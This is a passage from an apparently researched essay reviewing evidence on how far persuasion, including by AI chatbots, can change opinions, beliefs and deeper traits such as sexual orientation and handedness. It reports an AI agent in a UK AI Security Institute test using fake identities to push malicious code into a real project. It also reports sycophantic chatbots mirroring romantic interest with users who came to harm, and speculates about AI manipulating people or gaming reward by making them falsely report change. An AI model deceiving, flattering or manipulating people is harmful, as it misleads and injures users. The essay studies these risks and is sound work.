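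Beliefs moved by 15.7 points out of 100 on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive. The median change was close to zero when direction is taken into account. The study did not follow up with participants later.

Shen and colleagues also tested existing automated methods for spotting manipulation. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. A filter for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most.

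AI agents have also tried to deceive people outside such experiments. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Eastern Eye reported that the agent used fake identities to press for the code's approval. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* calls the test conditions deliberately permissive.

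### Weeks of conversation

Most experiments with chatbots last less than an hour, whereas many people talk to one every day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this regular contact in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They made these versions by altering the model's internal calculations, so users could not undo the differences by asking the model to behave differently.

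On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with the colder ones. They also saw the model more as a friend (14 points) and were keener to seek AI companionship in future (6 points). Yet people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session and only 4 points more by the twentieth. Moderate warmth created the strongest attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference.

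Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of developing dependency, meaning that over the month they wanted the AI more while liking it less. This figure includes users of the cold versions and people whose ratings would have drifted apart by chance, so it is not the share of people whom a warm chatbot made dependent. In the randomised comparison, warmth itself led to one additional case for every 23 people, or about four percentage points. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters, there was one additional case for every 11.

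The warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional health or social lives. People who discussed personal problems for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

These results go beyond changes of opinion, since the chatbot strengthened some people's desire for something. But the desire was for one particular thing, and it may have faded after Kirk and colleagues measured it at the end of the month. People who had only one conversation showed no such increase a month later.

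*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, with 981 people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

### Chatbot-related delusions

Some people have developed delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot, such as the belief that they have made a historic discovery or that the chatbot is conscious and loves them. The Daily Perspective's *Flattery and Romance* (2026) describes a Stanford analysis of 391,000 messages from 19 people whom chatbots had harmed. More than 80% of the chatbots' replies were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became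 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and the conversation lasted about twice as long.

The analysis suggests how a chatbot might keep a delusion going. Schein thought that isolated men in the Korean camps made poor judgements because they could not check their ideas against other people's. Someone who talks mainly to a sycophantic chatbot may have a similar problem, because it approves of ideas that a friend would question. But the researchers selected these 19 people because they had come to harm. Without similar records from users who stayed well, nobody can tell whether the flattery caused the delusions. Someone who is becoming manic may also send far more messages, and so receive far more flattery.

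Counting cases does not show whether chatbots cause psychosis either. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. But schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so a service of that size would have many psychotic users even if it caused no psychosis. Chatbot use is also so common that many people who become psychotic will have been using one beforehand. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a survey in which around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots.

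No ethics board would let researchers assign people at random to a chatbot that encourages delusions. Better evidence could come from following heavy and light users over time, or from checking whether new cases fall when a company makes its model less agreeable. Chatbots plausibly worsen some people's delusions and perhaps trigger a few, but there is no reliable estimate yet of how often.

### Who is most susceptible

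Schein noticed that communist explanations of personal misfortune appealed most to prisoners who had drifted through life or had joined the army after failing at everything else. But weak or disturbed people may not be the only ones who give in to intense pressure. Barker reports that psychologists who compared members of new religions with the general population found little sign that the members were abnormal.

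Whether someone can be persuaded may depend more on their circumstances than on their character. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) describes joining an abusive group as a series of small steps, often taken during a personal crisis, a family conflict or a lonely period. Ruth, the fictional teacher, might ignore a recruiter in an ordinary year and accept the same invitation a month after a divorce. If so, a personality test would be a poor predictor of when she could be persuaded.

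Researchers know even less about who is susceptible to AI. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful purchase decisions. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also seemed to, but these differences were not statistically significant. Because the experiment had 233 participants and compared several traits, even the self-esteem result could be due to chance.

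The forum essay *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* concludes that AI probably cannot currently manipulate individuals reliably enough to be a serious threat. That seems reasonable if the persuader needs one particular person. Finding someone who will yield is much easier, which matters for security wherever any one of many people would do. If each person independently had the 4% chance of lasting commitment seen among Barker's workshop guests, a recruiter who approached 100 guests would have about a 98% chance of winning over at least one.

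## What separates traits that resist from those that yield

How easily people yield depends on their circumstances and on what the persuader is trying to change. The forum commenter who raised conversion therapy expected heritable traits to be hard to change. The table compares attempts to change ten things about people. The heritability of the first seven is at least roughly known, and they are listed from least to most heritable.

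| Target | Heritability | When it settles | Strongest attempt | Change and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign accent | Near 0 | Childhood to early teens | Pronunciation training | d of 0.7 to 0.8, seldom a native accent; duration unclear |
| Handedness | About 25% | Before birth or in early childhood | Years of compulsory right-handed writing | Writing switched, usually for life; many other tasks did not |
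| Sexual orientation | About a third | By adolescence, perhaps before birth | Years of therapy, prayer and private effort | No detectable average change over two years |
| Phobia of animals | About a third | Childhood | Up to three hours of guided exposure | 18 of 20 patients much better or recovered four years later |
| Attitude to homosexuality | 36% | Often by early adulthood | Decades of campaigning and public debate | Americans who saw nothing wrong with it rose from 13% to 49% in 24 years |
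| Personality | About 40% | Stability levels off around 25 | Three months of coaching by app | About half a standard deviation, still there three months later |
| Body weight | About 75% | No fixed age | Years of intensive advice | 4.7% lost after eight years, against 2.1% with ordinary advice |
| Broad values | Uncertain in adults | Mostly by the twenties | A 30-minute exercise | d of 0.43 after four weeks |
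| Policy opinions | Unknown for the issues tested | At any age | One conversation with an AI | 12.9 points at first, 1.9 after five to ten months |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Unknown | At any age | Three rounds of chat with GPT-4 | Down by about 20% for at least two months |

The comparison is rough, because the attempts lasted from a few minutes to several decades and the results come in different units. Still, the changes don't shrink from the first row to the seventh, as they should if heritability made traits resist change. Sexual orientation, animal phobias and attitudes to homosexuality are about equally heritable. Yet therapists have found no reliable way to redirect sexual attraction, but they can often cure a fear of spiders in an afternoon. American attitudes to homosexuality changed greatly within a generation.

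### Handedness, accents and body weight

About one person in ten is left-handed. Twin studies estimate the heritability of handedness at only about 25% (Zheng, McBride and colleagues, 2020, *Prevalence and heritability of handedness*). *The molecular genetics of hand preference revisited* reports an even lower estimate from common DNA variants, 1.8% for left-handedness in the UK Biobank. By the commenter's reasoning, teachers should have had little trouble making left-handed children right-handed.

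Porac, Coren and Searleman (1986), in *Environmental factors in hand preference formation*, surveyed 650 young adults and found that 8% had come under pressure to switch to the right hand. For writing, the pressure often worked. Stetter, Sattler and colleagues (2023), in *Handwriting kinematics during learning to write with the dominant left hand*, cite measurements of pen movements in which converted left-handers wrote as fluently with the right hand as people born right-handed. But converted left-handers commonly kept using the left hand for many other everyday tasks. Schools had changed which hand they wrote with but left most of their hand preference intact, much as some men who went through efforts to change their sexual orientation stopped having sex with men but still desired them.

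Brain scans show a similar split. In *Can left-handedness be switched?* (2007), Klöppel, Vongerichten and colleagues scanned 16 converted left-handers, 16 right-handers and 16 left-handers who had never switched, while they moved their index fingers. In areas that carry out movements, the left half of the brain, which controls the right hand, was more active the more right-handed a person had become. Areas involved in planning movements had not switched sides, and Klöppel and colleagues conclude that training cannot switch them, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 16 converted people. Some of these areas were also more active in the converted group than in either comparison group, so the scans may partly reflect the effort of overriding a preference.

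HealthDay's *Why are you right or left handed?* (2026) describes experiments in which people wrote with a pen taped to each elbow. They wrote equally badly with both elbows at first and improved equally with practice, which suggests that the dominant hand owes its skill to a lifetime of use. The experiments did not test preference for one side, which develops in the womb, before any practice, and probably determines which hand gets the practice.

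Accents are a more extreme case, because genes have almost no influence on which accent a person has. A baby adopted from Lyon into a family in Leeds will grow up with a Leeds accent. Yet adults find a foreign accent very hard to lose. James Flege and colleagues (1995) recorded 240 Italian immigrants who had lived in Canada for an average of 32 years. The age at which they had started learning English accounted for 59% of the variation in how foreign they sounded.

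Training improves learners' pronunciation. Ngo, Chen and Lai combined 15 studies of learners who practised with speech-recognition software and found that pronunciation improved by 0.69 standard deviations. Mahdi and Mohsen (2024) combined 18 studies of a method that plays learners the same sounds in many voices, and found an improvement of 0.77. These gains are larger than those in the main personality trial, though better pronunciation is still far from a native accent. A few adults do acquire one. In the 1990s Theo Bongaerts and colleagues found some exceptionally good Dutch learners whom English listeners could not tell from native speakers.

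Genes may still affect how well somebody learns. *Two by two*, a study of 604 pairs of British twins aged 14, estimated the heritability of achievement in a second language at 67%, based on teachers' assessments. It did not measure accent. Heritability depends on which trait is measured, and the accent a person starts with is a separate trait from the talent for acquiring another.

Body weight is at the other end of the range. Cathy Elks and colleagues (2012) reviewed twin studies of body mass index, which is weight adjusted for height, and found a median heritability of 75%. Advice has a weak effect on weight. In the American trial Look AHEAD, 5,145 overweight adults with type 2 diabetes received either ordinary diabetes education or an intensive programme of diet, exercise and counselling. After one year, the intensive group had lost 8.6% of their weight. After eight years, they were only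 4.7% below their starting weight, compared with 2.1% for the other group.

Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, which reduces appetite, cause far more weight loss. John Wilding and colleagues published a trial in 2021 in which 1,961 adults received diet and exercise advice and weekly injections of either semaglutide, one of these drugs, or a placebo. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost 14.9% of their weight and the placebo group 2.4%. Participants whom the researchers followed for a year after the injections and advice stopped regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost.

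Weight supports the commenter on one point, since it is highly heritable and did resist persuasion. But it also shows that a heritable trait can change a great deal with the right means, though in this case the means was injections, not persuasion.

### Tesser's experiments on attitudes

Heritability might still predict resistance among traits of the same kind. The psychologist Abraham Tesser tested this for attitudes in 1993, using heritability estimates from a study of British twins. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, and attitudes to the death penalty and religion were among the clearly heritable ones. *Social influence constrained by the heritability of attitudes* (Schwab, 2014) summarises his findings. People answered questions faster when the attitude was more heritable. They preferred strangers who shared their more heritable attitudes, whether as friends, partners or spouses.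 When Tesser misled them about what other participants thought, they moved less towards the supposed majority on the more heritable attitudes.

Later experiments also mostly found that more heritable attitudes are harder to change. In *Attitude heritability, attitude change and physiological responsivity* (1998), Tesser, Whitaker and colleagues had 34 people write an essay against their own view. Doing so often shifts the writer's opinion, but the more heritable attitudes shifted less. Martin Bourgeois (2002) found that group discussion made people's views converge more on less heritable attitudes than on more heritable ones. Bourgeois also surveyed students in halls of residence at the end of the year. Their less heritable attitudes tended to cluster by floor, as if students on the same floor had influenced each other, while their more heritable attitudes clustered less.

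Nearly all this research used the same British heritability estimates, so Schwab took new ones from *The heritability of attitudes* (Olson et al., 2001), a study of 336 pairs of twins. In Schwab's experiment, 96 American students in groups of three discussed two topics for six minutes each, one on which attitudes are more heritable and one on which they are less so. On a seven-point scale, their attitudes changed by an average of 0.71 points on the more heritable topics and 0.91 on the less heritable ones. Schwab calls the difference marginal (p = 0.08), but that test counts only differences in the predicted direction, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.15. The published effect size of d = 0.30 also looks too high, since a difference of 0.20 points with a standard deviation of about 1 gives a d of about 0.2.

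The results for whole groups were clearer. The spread of opinion within a group shrank by 30% on less heritable topics but did not shrink on more heritable ones. This calculation left out eight of the 32 groups, five because their members had agreed from the start and three because their results were extreme.

A bigger difficulty is the choice of topics. The more heritable attitudes included those on abortion, the death penalty and euthanasia, while the less heritable ones were on access to birth control and castration as a punishment for sex crimes. Most students have heard people argue about abortion for years, but few have thought much about castration. Familiarity alone could explain why their views on abortion moved less, and adding more students would not solve this because the topics would be the same. Schwab cites a finding by Olson et al. that heritability accounts for about 25%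 of the variation in how strong and important attitudes are. People may hold on to heritable attitudes because those attitudes matter to them. If so, asking people how much they care about an issue would predict their resistance better than a twin study would.

Tesser's idea has held up in several fairly small tests. Heritability is probably somewhat related to resistance among attitudes, but it is a poor predictor of resistance across different kinds of trait.

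### Early formation

Handedness, accents and sexual orientation all take shape early in life, so traits that settle in childhood may be the ones that persist. This would explain why an accent can persist without any genetic cause. It also fits a small study of people who had become left-handed, probably because of nerve damage to the right arm at birth and not because of their genes. Surgeons later repaired the nerves, and eight patients then trained to use the right hand. None switched completely, according to *Changing handedness after nerve reconstruction in brachial plexus birth palsy*. However, a repaired arm may still work less well than a healthy one, which would give these patients a good reason to keep using the left.

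Stetter and colleagues followed 11 left-handers who had been taught to write with the right hand as children and who practised writing with the left again for 20 to 25 minutes a day over two years. Afterwards, these adults could make simple pen movements with the left hand faster than people who had written left-handed all their lives, but they still wrote sentences more slowly and less automatically. Two years of practice had not fully undone their childhood schooling, even though that schooling had never removed their preference for the left hand. Training, as well as biology, can evidently make a trait hard to change. The 11 were not typical, though, because the researchers accepted only people who still used the left hand for other things, which excluded anyone whose handedness had switched completely.

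Other traits that form early are easy to change. Animal phobias usually begin in childhood and can last for decades. Lars-Göran Öst (1989) treated 20 patients with specific phobias, each in a single session of up to three hours, guiding them step by step towards what they feared until the fear subsided. About four years later, 18 were much better or had recovered. The study had no control group, but fears that had lasted for years were unlikely to disappear by coincidence at the time of treatment, and later controlled trials have also found the method effective.

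Religious affiliation also starts in childhood, but a Pew Research Center survey from 2023 and 2024 found that 35% of American adults no longer had the religion they were raised in. An early start seems to matter most for skills such as speech and writing, which people learn through constant practice and then perform without thinking. It is a weaker predictor of whether someone will keep a belief or a fear.

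### Claims that evidence can correct

A persuader who can only talk has an advantage where a view depends on facts. Someone who opposes a policy because of its cost may change their mind on hearing that it is cheap. By this reasoning, argument should easily change opinions and beliefs, have less effect on personality, and hardly affect attraction, accent or handedness.

The prediction fits the extreme cases well. Chatbots changed policy opinions and conspiracy beliefs mainly by supplying facts, but facts can't refute an attraction. A man whose church disapproves of his desires usually knows that already, so telling him gives him no new information.

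But the prediction fails in both directions. Opinions of presidential candidates depend partly on facts, yet chatbots moved American voters only slightly, perhaps because party loyalty mattered more. A phobia barely depends on beliefs. Many people who fear house spiders know the spiders are harmless, and telling them so again does nothing, but spending an afternoon facing a spider with a therapist often works. Coaching and training also changed personality and pronunciation through practice, with little need to correct false beliefs.

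Evidence is also a poor predictor of how long a change will last. The AI's effect on British policy opinions was large at first but had mostly disappeared within a year, although the facts had presumably changed little. People forget reasons, hear others and go back to their usual sources.

### Feelings that keep restoring a trait

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a person or machine repeats whatever brings reward, to explain why parental influence fades. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes argues that each person has built-in reactions that make some thoughts and actions feel good and others bad, and that these reactions differ between people partly for genetic reasons. Over a lifetime, people try many ways of living, with different friends, jobs and partners, and settle into those that feel best. As a result,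 adults' personalities are heritable even though people learn nearly everything they think and do.

On this account, parents are at a great disadvantage. They might praise a child a few times a day for behaviour they notice, and the child may not enjoy the praise. But a child who likes defying her parents gets a small reward for every defiant thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day in Byrnes's illustration. She may behave as they wish while she lives with them, then find out what suits her after she leaves.

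Therapists trying to change a patient's sexual orientation had the same problem. Whatever they said for an hour a week, the patient still found it rewarding each time he noticed a handsome man. Similarly, advice about losing weight doesn't reduce a dieter's hunger, so he has to resist it several times a day, whereas semaglutide reduces the hunger. When people stop taking the drug, their hunger returns and they regain most of the weight.

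*Attitude heritability and attitude reinforcement* (Tesser and Crelia, 1994) similarly suggests that people may build social niches around their heritable attitudes. This would fit their preference for friends who share those attitudes. The friends would then keep reinforcing the attitudes, as would people's own feelings.

Byrnes accepts that some traits, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias, persist whether or not they suit the adult. The lasting effect of Nazi schooling is also hard to reconcile with his view that adults tend to keep the traits that suit them, because postwar Germany did not reward antisemitism. Coached changes in personality could test this view. If people's own reactions pull them back, the changes should fade once the coaching ends, unless the new habits turn out to feel good. Three months of follow-up is too short to show whether the changes last.

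The more serious weakness is that the account can explain almost any result. If a convert keeps her new religion, one can say it suited her, and if she leaves, one can say it didn't. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to measure people's built-in reactions before anyone tried to change them. The weight-loss drugs come closest to such a test, because they alter a feeling directly and the behaviour follows.

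The account does make a useful distinction between introducing people to something they will enjoy and persuading them to keep doing something they dislike. In *Heritability*, a later essay, Byrnes points out that people can go a lifetime without discovering something they would have enjoyed because nobody introduced them to it. Suppose a friend persuades Ruth, the fictional teacher, to attend her first choir rehearsal. If she loves it, that one conversation may change how she spends her Thursday evenings for the next twenty years. If she hates it, the friend will have to persuade her again every week.

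### The rise in acceptance of homosexuality

Byrnes uses American opinion on gay marriage to show that adults keep learning, and writes that almost everybody once opposed it and now almost nobody does. This overstates the change, but the change was still large. Gallup found that support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% of Americans in 1996 to a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023, and was 68% in 2025.

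Views on homosexuality itself changed as much. Jean Twenge, Ryne Sherman and Brooke Wells (2016) analysed the General Social Survey and found that the share of adults who saw nothing wrong with sex between people of the same sex rose from 13% in 1990 to 49% in 2014. Average acceptance rose by 0.75 standard deviations between the early 1970s and the early 2010s. Younger generations were more tolerant, but most of the shift came from people of all ages changing at around the same time. The survey interviews that Kiley and Vaisey analysed also show lasting changes in individuals' views on gay rights.

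Attitudes toward homosexuality are about as heritable as sexual orientation. Karin Verweij and colleagues (2008) studied 4,688 Australian twins and attributed 36% of the variation in these attitudes to genes. Many of the people who changed their attitudes had also grown up when nearly everyone around them disapproved. Neither heritability nor early learning prevented the change. Evidence may have helped, as when people learned that a friend or a daughter was gay and saw that their fears about gay people did not fit her. Campaigns, television, court rulings and party leaders all pushed in the same direction over those decades, so nobody can say how much of the shift persuasion caused.

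The share of Americans who call themselves lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender also rose, from 3.5% in 2012 to 9.3% in 2024, according to Gallup. More than half of the people in the 2024 figure identify as bisexual. Identity can change while attraction stays the same, so the rise does not prove that culture has changed people's orientation. Suppose that 10% of women have always felt some attraction to women. If a quarter of them used to call themselves bisexual and half now do, the share of all women who identify as bisexual doubles from 2.5% to 5% without any change in attraction.

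Behaviour has changed too. Twenge and colleagues found that between the early 1990s and the early 2010s, the share of women who had had a female partner since turning 18 rose from 3.6% to 8.7%, and the share of men who had had a male partner rose from 4.5% to 8.2%. Most of the increase came from people who had had partners of both sexes, and the share with only same-sex partners showed little consistent change. As with the younger people in the UK Biobank, greater freedom could explain much of this. Some people's attractions may also have changed, since experience and opportunity could influence desire in people open to both sexes. These surveys can't rule that out, but they provide no evidence that exclusive attraction to one sex has become easier to redirect.

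### From easiest to hardest

No single predictor accounts for all these cases. Two questions together predict resistance better than heritability or age does: whether evidence bears on the trait, and whether the person's own feelings or habits keep restoring it. The traits below are ordered by how far communication, including coaching and training, has moved them in a chosen direction.

1. Beliefs about particular facts and opinions on particular policies move most easily. Large randomised experiments support this placement well, although much of the change in policy opinions fades within months.
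2. Views of familiar politicians and of social groups move less in a single conversation, and experiments support that well too. They can move very far over decades, for reasons that nobody has managed to separate.
3. Specific fears, pronunciation, personality and body weight change in people who want to change them and work at it. The evidence is strong for fears, which often go completely. For the other three it is good enough to show a partial change, but their order relative to each other is a guess.
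4. Broad values probably belong about here, but this is the least certain placement. Experiments have shifted people's priorities for a few weeks, and hardly anyone has tried for months with the intensity of therapy.
5. Underlying hand preference and exclusive sexual attraction have resisted most. Their place at the bottom is well supported for the methods people have used, though the evidence cannot show which of the two is harder to change.

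## Whether human failures bound a better persuader

No known form of talking, praying or training reliably redirects exclusive sexual attraction. Anyone who concludes from this that AI could not do it either is assuming that no communicator can change what people have failed to change through communication. No experiment has tested this assumption directly, because nobody has tried using a persuader more skilled than humans to change a disposition.

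### Reasons to expect AI to fail too

An argument gives someone a reason to change a belief. If a man's attraction to men does not rest on any belief, a better argument would not change it. An AI could refute everything he thinks about homosexuality without changing his desires.

The forum essay *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that a conversation allows a persuader to do little. A chess program far stronger than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces, and an AI that can only exchange words with someone may be similarly handicapped. The essay quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

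The variety of past methods also suggests that skill makes little difference. Psychoanalysts, hypnotists, behaviour therapists and pastors tried to change sexual orientation in very different ways, and none of them found a reliable method. No approach clearly worked even a little better than the others, so there is no clear trend that a superhuman persuader might extend.

Many of the subjects also wanted to change. Persuaders use much of their skill to win trust and overcome objections, but a devout man who sought out a therapist already trusted the therapist and wanted the same result. An AI that was far better at winning people over would have had little to add.

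Hackenburg and colleagues, discussing how far AI persuasion might go, note that some theories set limits on persuasion in general. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans can't have evolved to believe whatever others tell them, because liars would have exploited such people so badly that the victims would have done better to stop listening. He argues that people compare a claim with what they already believe and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. In his view, propaganda and advertising mostly fail, and they succeed mainly when they fit what the audience already thinks.

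This theory gives less reason to expect people to resist AI persuaders than human ones. Mercier accepts that good arguments and trustworthy sources change minds, and a superhuman persuader would be very good at seeming to provide both. In the British policy experiments, participants barely noticed when a persuader's claims were false. Checks that evolved among human speakers may work poorly against a machine that can produce a dozen plausible claims in a second.

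### How much a run of failures proves

How strongly past failures count as evidence against change depends on how likely the methods were to work if change was possible. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that some form of communication can change a certain trait and that none can, and then ten methods fail. If each had an independent 20% chance of working on a changeable trait, all ten would fail on such a trait only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). By Bayes' rule, the probability that no communication can change the trait rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.11), or about 90%. But if each method had only a 2% chance, because the therapists had misunderstood the trait, ten failures would be likely even if the trait could be changed (0.98¹⁰, or 82%), and the probability rises only to about 55%.

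Therapists' misunderstanding of sexual orientation makes the lower figure more plausible. Therapists also had little reliable feedback. Supporters of aversion therapy claimed to cure as many as half their patients, but the historian Elise Chenier, whom Blakemore quotes on History.com, notes that they never satisfactorily documented this. A therapist who believes half his patients are cured has little reason to look for a better method. The variety of methods may also be misleading, since ten approaches that lack the same piece of knowledge will all fail for the same reason.

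The history of phobia treatment shows how this kind of inference can go wrong. In the early twentieth century, many patients with phobias went through long psychoanalysis and kept their fear. An observer might have concluded that talking could not cure a phobia. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Joseph Wolpe began teaching patients to relax while they imagined, in gradual steps, what they feared. Therapists later found that facing the real thing often worked within hours. In these treatments the therapist persuades the patient to do something that removes the fear, rather than arguing the fear away. A persuader who can talk people into new experiences is therefore not limited to changing traits that rest on beliefs.

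But the same history supports the sceptics. Aversion therapy came from the same school of behaviour therapy at around the same time, and its practitioners could not redirect attraction even though their theories of learning helped to cure fears. These failures should make a limit seem somewhat more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

### Combining the best persuaders

Believers in superhuman persuasion often point to exceptional salespeople, politicians and cult leaders, who can win over listeners who would have ignored anyone else. Perhaps nearly everybody would yield to at least one of these people, even though none of them succeeds with everybody. If so, an AI that had learned all their methods and could tell which one suited each listener would be far more persuasive than any single human.

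The share of people whom at least one gifted persuader could win over depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose that each of 50 persuaders can win over 4% of the population. If susceptibility to one is unrelated to susceptibility to the others, about 87% of people would yield to at least one (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). If all 50 appeal to the same suggestible people, the figure stays at 4%. There seems to be no good measurement of the overlap.

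Exceptional persuaders may also owe much of their success to circumstances. *Levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of Rasputin, the faith healer who gained great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife. The couple believed he could help their haemophiliac son, and the tsarina was desperate, foreign-born and isolated. Other people at court saw through Rasputin, and some of them murdered him. An AI that copied his manner would lack those favourable circumstances. The essay considers it unlikely that AI could do more than match the most charismatic people in history while tailoring its approach to very many listeners at once, or that fully individual messages would do much better than about a hundred types of message for a hundred types of person.

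The British experiments support that doubt, because personal information added so little to AI's effect. However, those models knew only a few details about each person, and an AI that had read someone's messages for ten years would know far more. Like parents and churches, it could keep trying for years, but unlike them, it could respond at every moment of the day. According to Byrnes, parents' occasional praise cannot compete with a child's own feelings. A constant AI companion might compete better if the person cared about its approval.

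The forum discussion *Slightly super persuasion will do* points out that AI can produce images, video and sound in conversations, as well as text. It also suggests that a likeable AI might get several talented people attached to it and have them do some of the persuading.

None of this helps much with exclusive sexual attraction. The combination argument works only if each persuader succeeds with somebody, but there is no well-documented case of anyone deliberately redirecting an exclusive attraction. An AI could combine every method therapists have used and still have nothing that works, so it would have to discover something new.

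### Learning from feedback

AI has become very good at chess and programming partly because a computer can quickly check whether a move or a program worked. Some sceptics argue that AI cannot improve at persuasion in the same way, because there is no easy way to measure how much a message has changed someone.

This objection no longer holds for opinions, because Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on measured changes of opinion. General training by AI companies can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in their effect on opinions. The researchers also used a statistical model to find the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training. Conversations with those combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially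 disagreed.

Lasting change is much harder to train for. Most of the immediate effect on opinions disappears within months, so rewarding a model for immediate shifts may do little to train it to produce lasting ones. To reward personality changes that last two years, a developer would have to wait two years in every round of training, even if it ran thousands of conversations in parallel.

An AI rewarded whenever people report that they have changed might learn to make them say so whether or not it was true. The therapy programmes that supplied Spitzer's interview subjects may have unintentionally done something similar.

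Simulation might avoid the delay. One suggestion in the discussion of *Slightly super persuasion will do* is that an AI could simulate a person, try different approaches and keep those that work. A simulation based on records of how people talk could probably predict their replies to an argument about taxes. To predict what would change their sexual attraction, it would need an accurate account of what produces it, and no researcher has one. An AI that made major discoveries in neuroscience might eventually build such a simulation, but it would first need data on real brains.

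### What AI's present lead reveals

AI already persuades people beyond the human range on one kind of target, their opinions. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, AI moved opinions about four points further than coached debaters did in a 14-minute text chat. Human skill varied surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the groups of human persuaders in the first two experiments and estimated a standard deviation between individuals of only about 0.7 points. An observer who knew only the human results could easily have mistaken the top of that range for a psychological limit.

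A similar caution applies to research on written messages. Bocconi University's *Why bigger AI doesn't mean better influence* describes an apparent ceiling on how persuasive a single AI message can be, and adds that conversation or tailored arguments might shift it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were more persuasive than written messages, so the ceiling was a limit on messages rather than on how far people can be persuaded. The gains from extra computing power in those experiments also showed no clear sign of levelling off, since a curve fit the data no better than a straight line.

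But the AI's lead over humans came largely from supplying more information faster, which gives little reason to expect it to have power over traits that don't depend on information. AI may not even need to understand the person it is persuading. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals' effects, and the target knows only five of them. Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but a target who learned all the facts would choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, and then decide which facts to reveal.

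In some games the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values on the screen, and in others the persuader had to ask about them. The target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own values. The table shows how often human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Humans | o3 |
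|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| Person in a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person in a role | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own values | Shown | 54% | 94% |

Revealing facts at random would succeed against the program less than 10% of the time. When o3 had to ask the program about its knowledge and values, it did no better than this, while humans did much better. Against people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, but its lead was statistically significant only when the target's knowledge and values were shown on the screen. In the role-playing games where they were hidden, o3 asked about them only 0.4 times per game on average. Its messages in those games convinced 51% of people but would have succeeded against the program only 2% of the time.

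People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered information. They may also have been willing to go along with the persuader when they lost nothing by it. In the role-playing games, they never chose a proposal that served their assigned values worse than the one the program would have chosen, so o3 did not succeed by talking them into bad decisions. When people used their own values, persuaders may also have changed how much those people cared about a proposal's different effects. That result is less certain because Moore and colleagues had to infer people's values from a short survey and discarded more than half of the games, mostly because a target's first choice did not match the survey. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

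The experiment can support opposite predictions. If o3 persuaded people without working out what they thought, a newer model that could work this out might be considerably more persuasive. But human persuaders, who had shown they could do it, rarely did so when the target was a person, so planning around someone's thoughts may add little in ordinary conversation. Moore and colleagues suspect that it matters more with people who think carefully about what they hear, but they did not test this.

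AI's record so far is therefore good evidence that the best human persuaders can be outdone at changing opinions, but it is almost no evidence about changing dispositions.

### Changing a trait without persuasion

Even if no words could change a trait, something else might. For any action a person is physically able to take, some brain state would presumably produce it. Researchers can trigger seizures in rats by making certain brain cells sensitive to light and then shining light on them. *Levels of superpersuasion* cites these experiments but stresses that they are very different from conversation. Someone who only talks to a person learns little about the exact state of that person's brain and has few ways to alter it. Weight-loss drugs already show the difference, because they achieve what years of advice could not.

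Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu made a similar distinction for sexual orientation in a 2014 paper on biotechnology, which Vierra and Earp summarise in *Born this way?*. Existing drugs can weaken sexual desire whatever its object, some by suppressing testosterone and others, including some antidepressants, as a side effect. No existing drug redirects desire from one sex to the other, but Earp and his colleagues see no good reason to think that this will always be impossible. Every desire depends on the brain, so a sufficiently detailed understanding of the brain might allow someone to change it. This is a reasonable argument about what may be possible in principle, but it doesn't establish when it might happen or whether talking could ever have the same effect.

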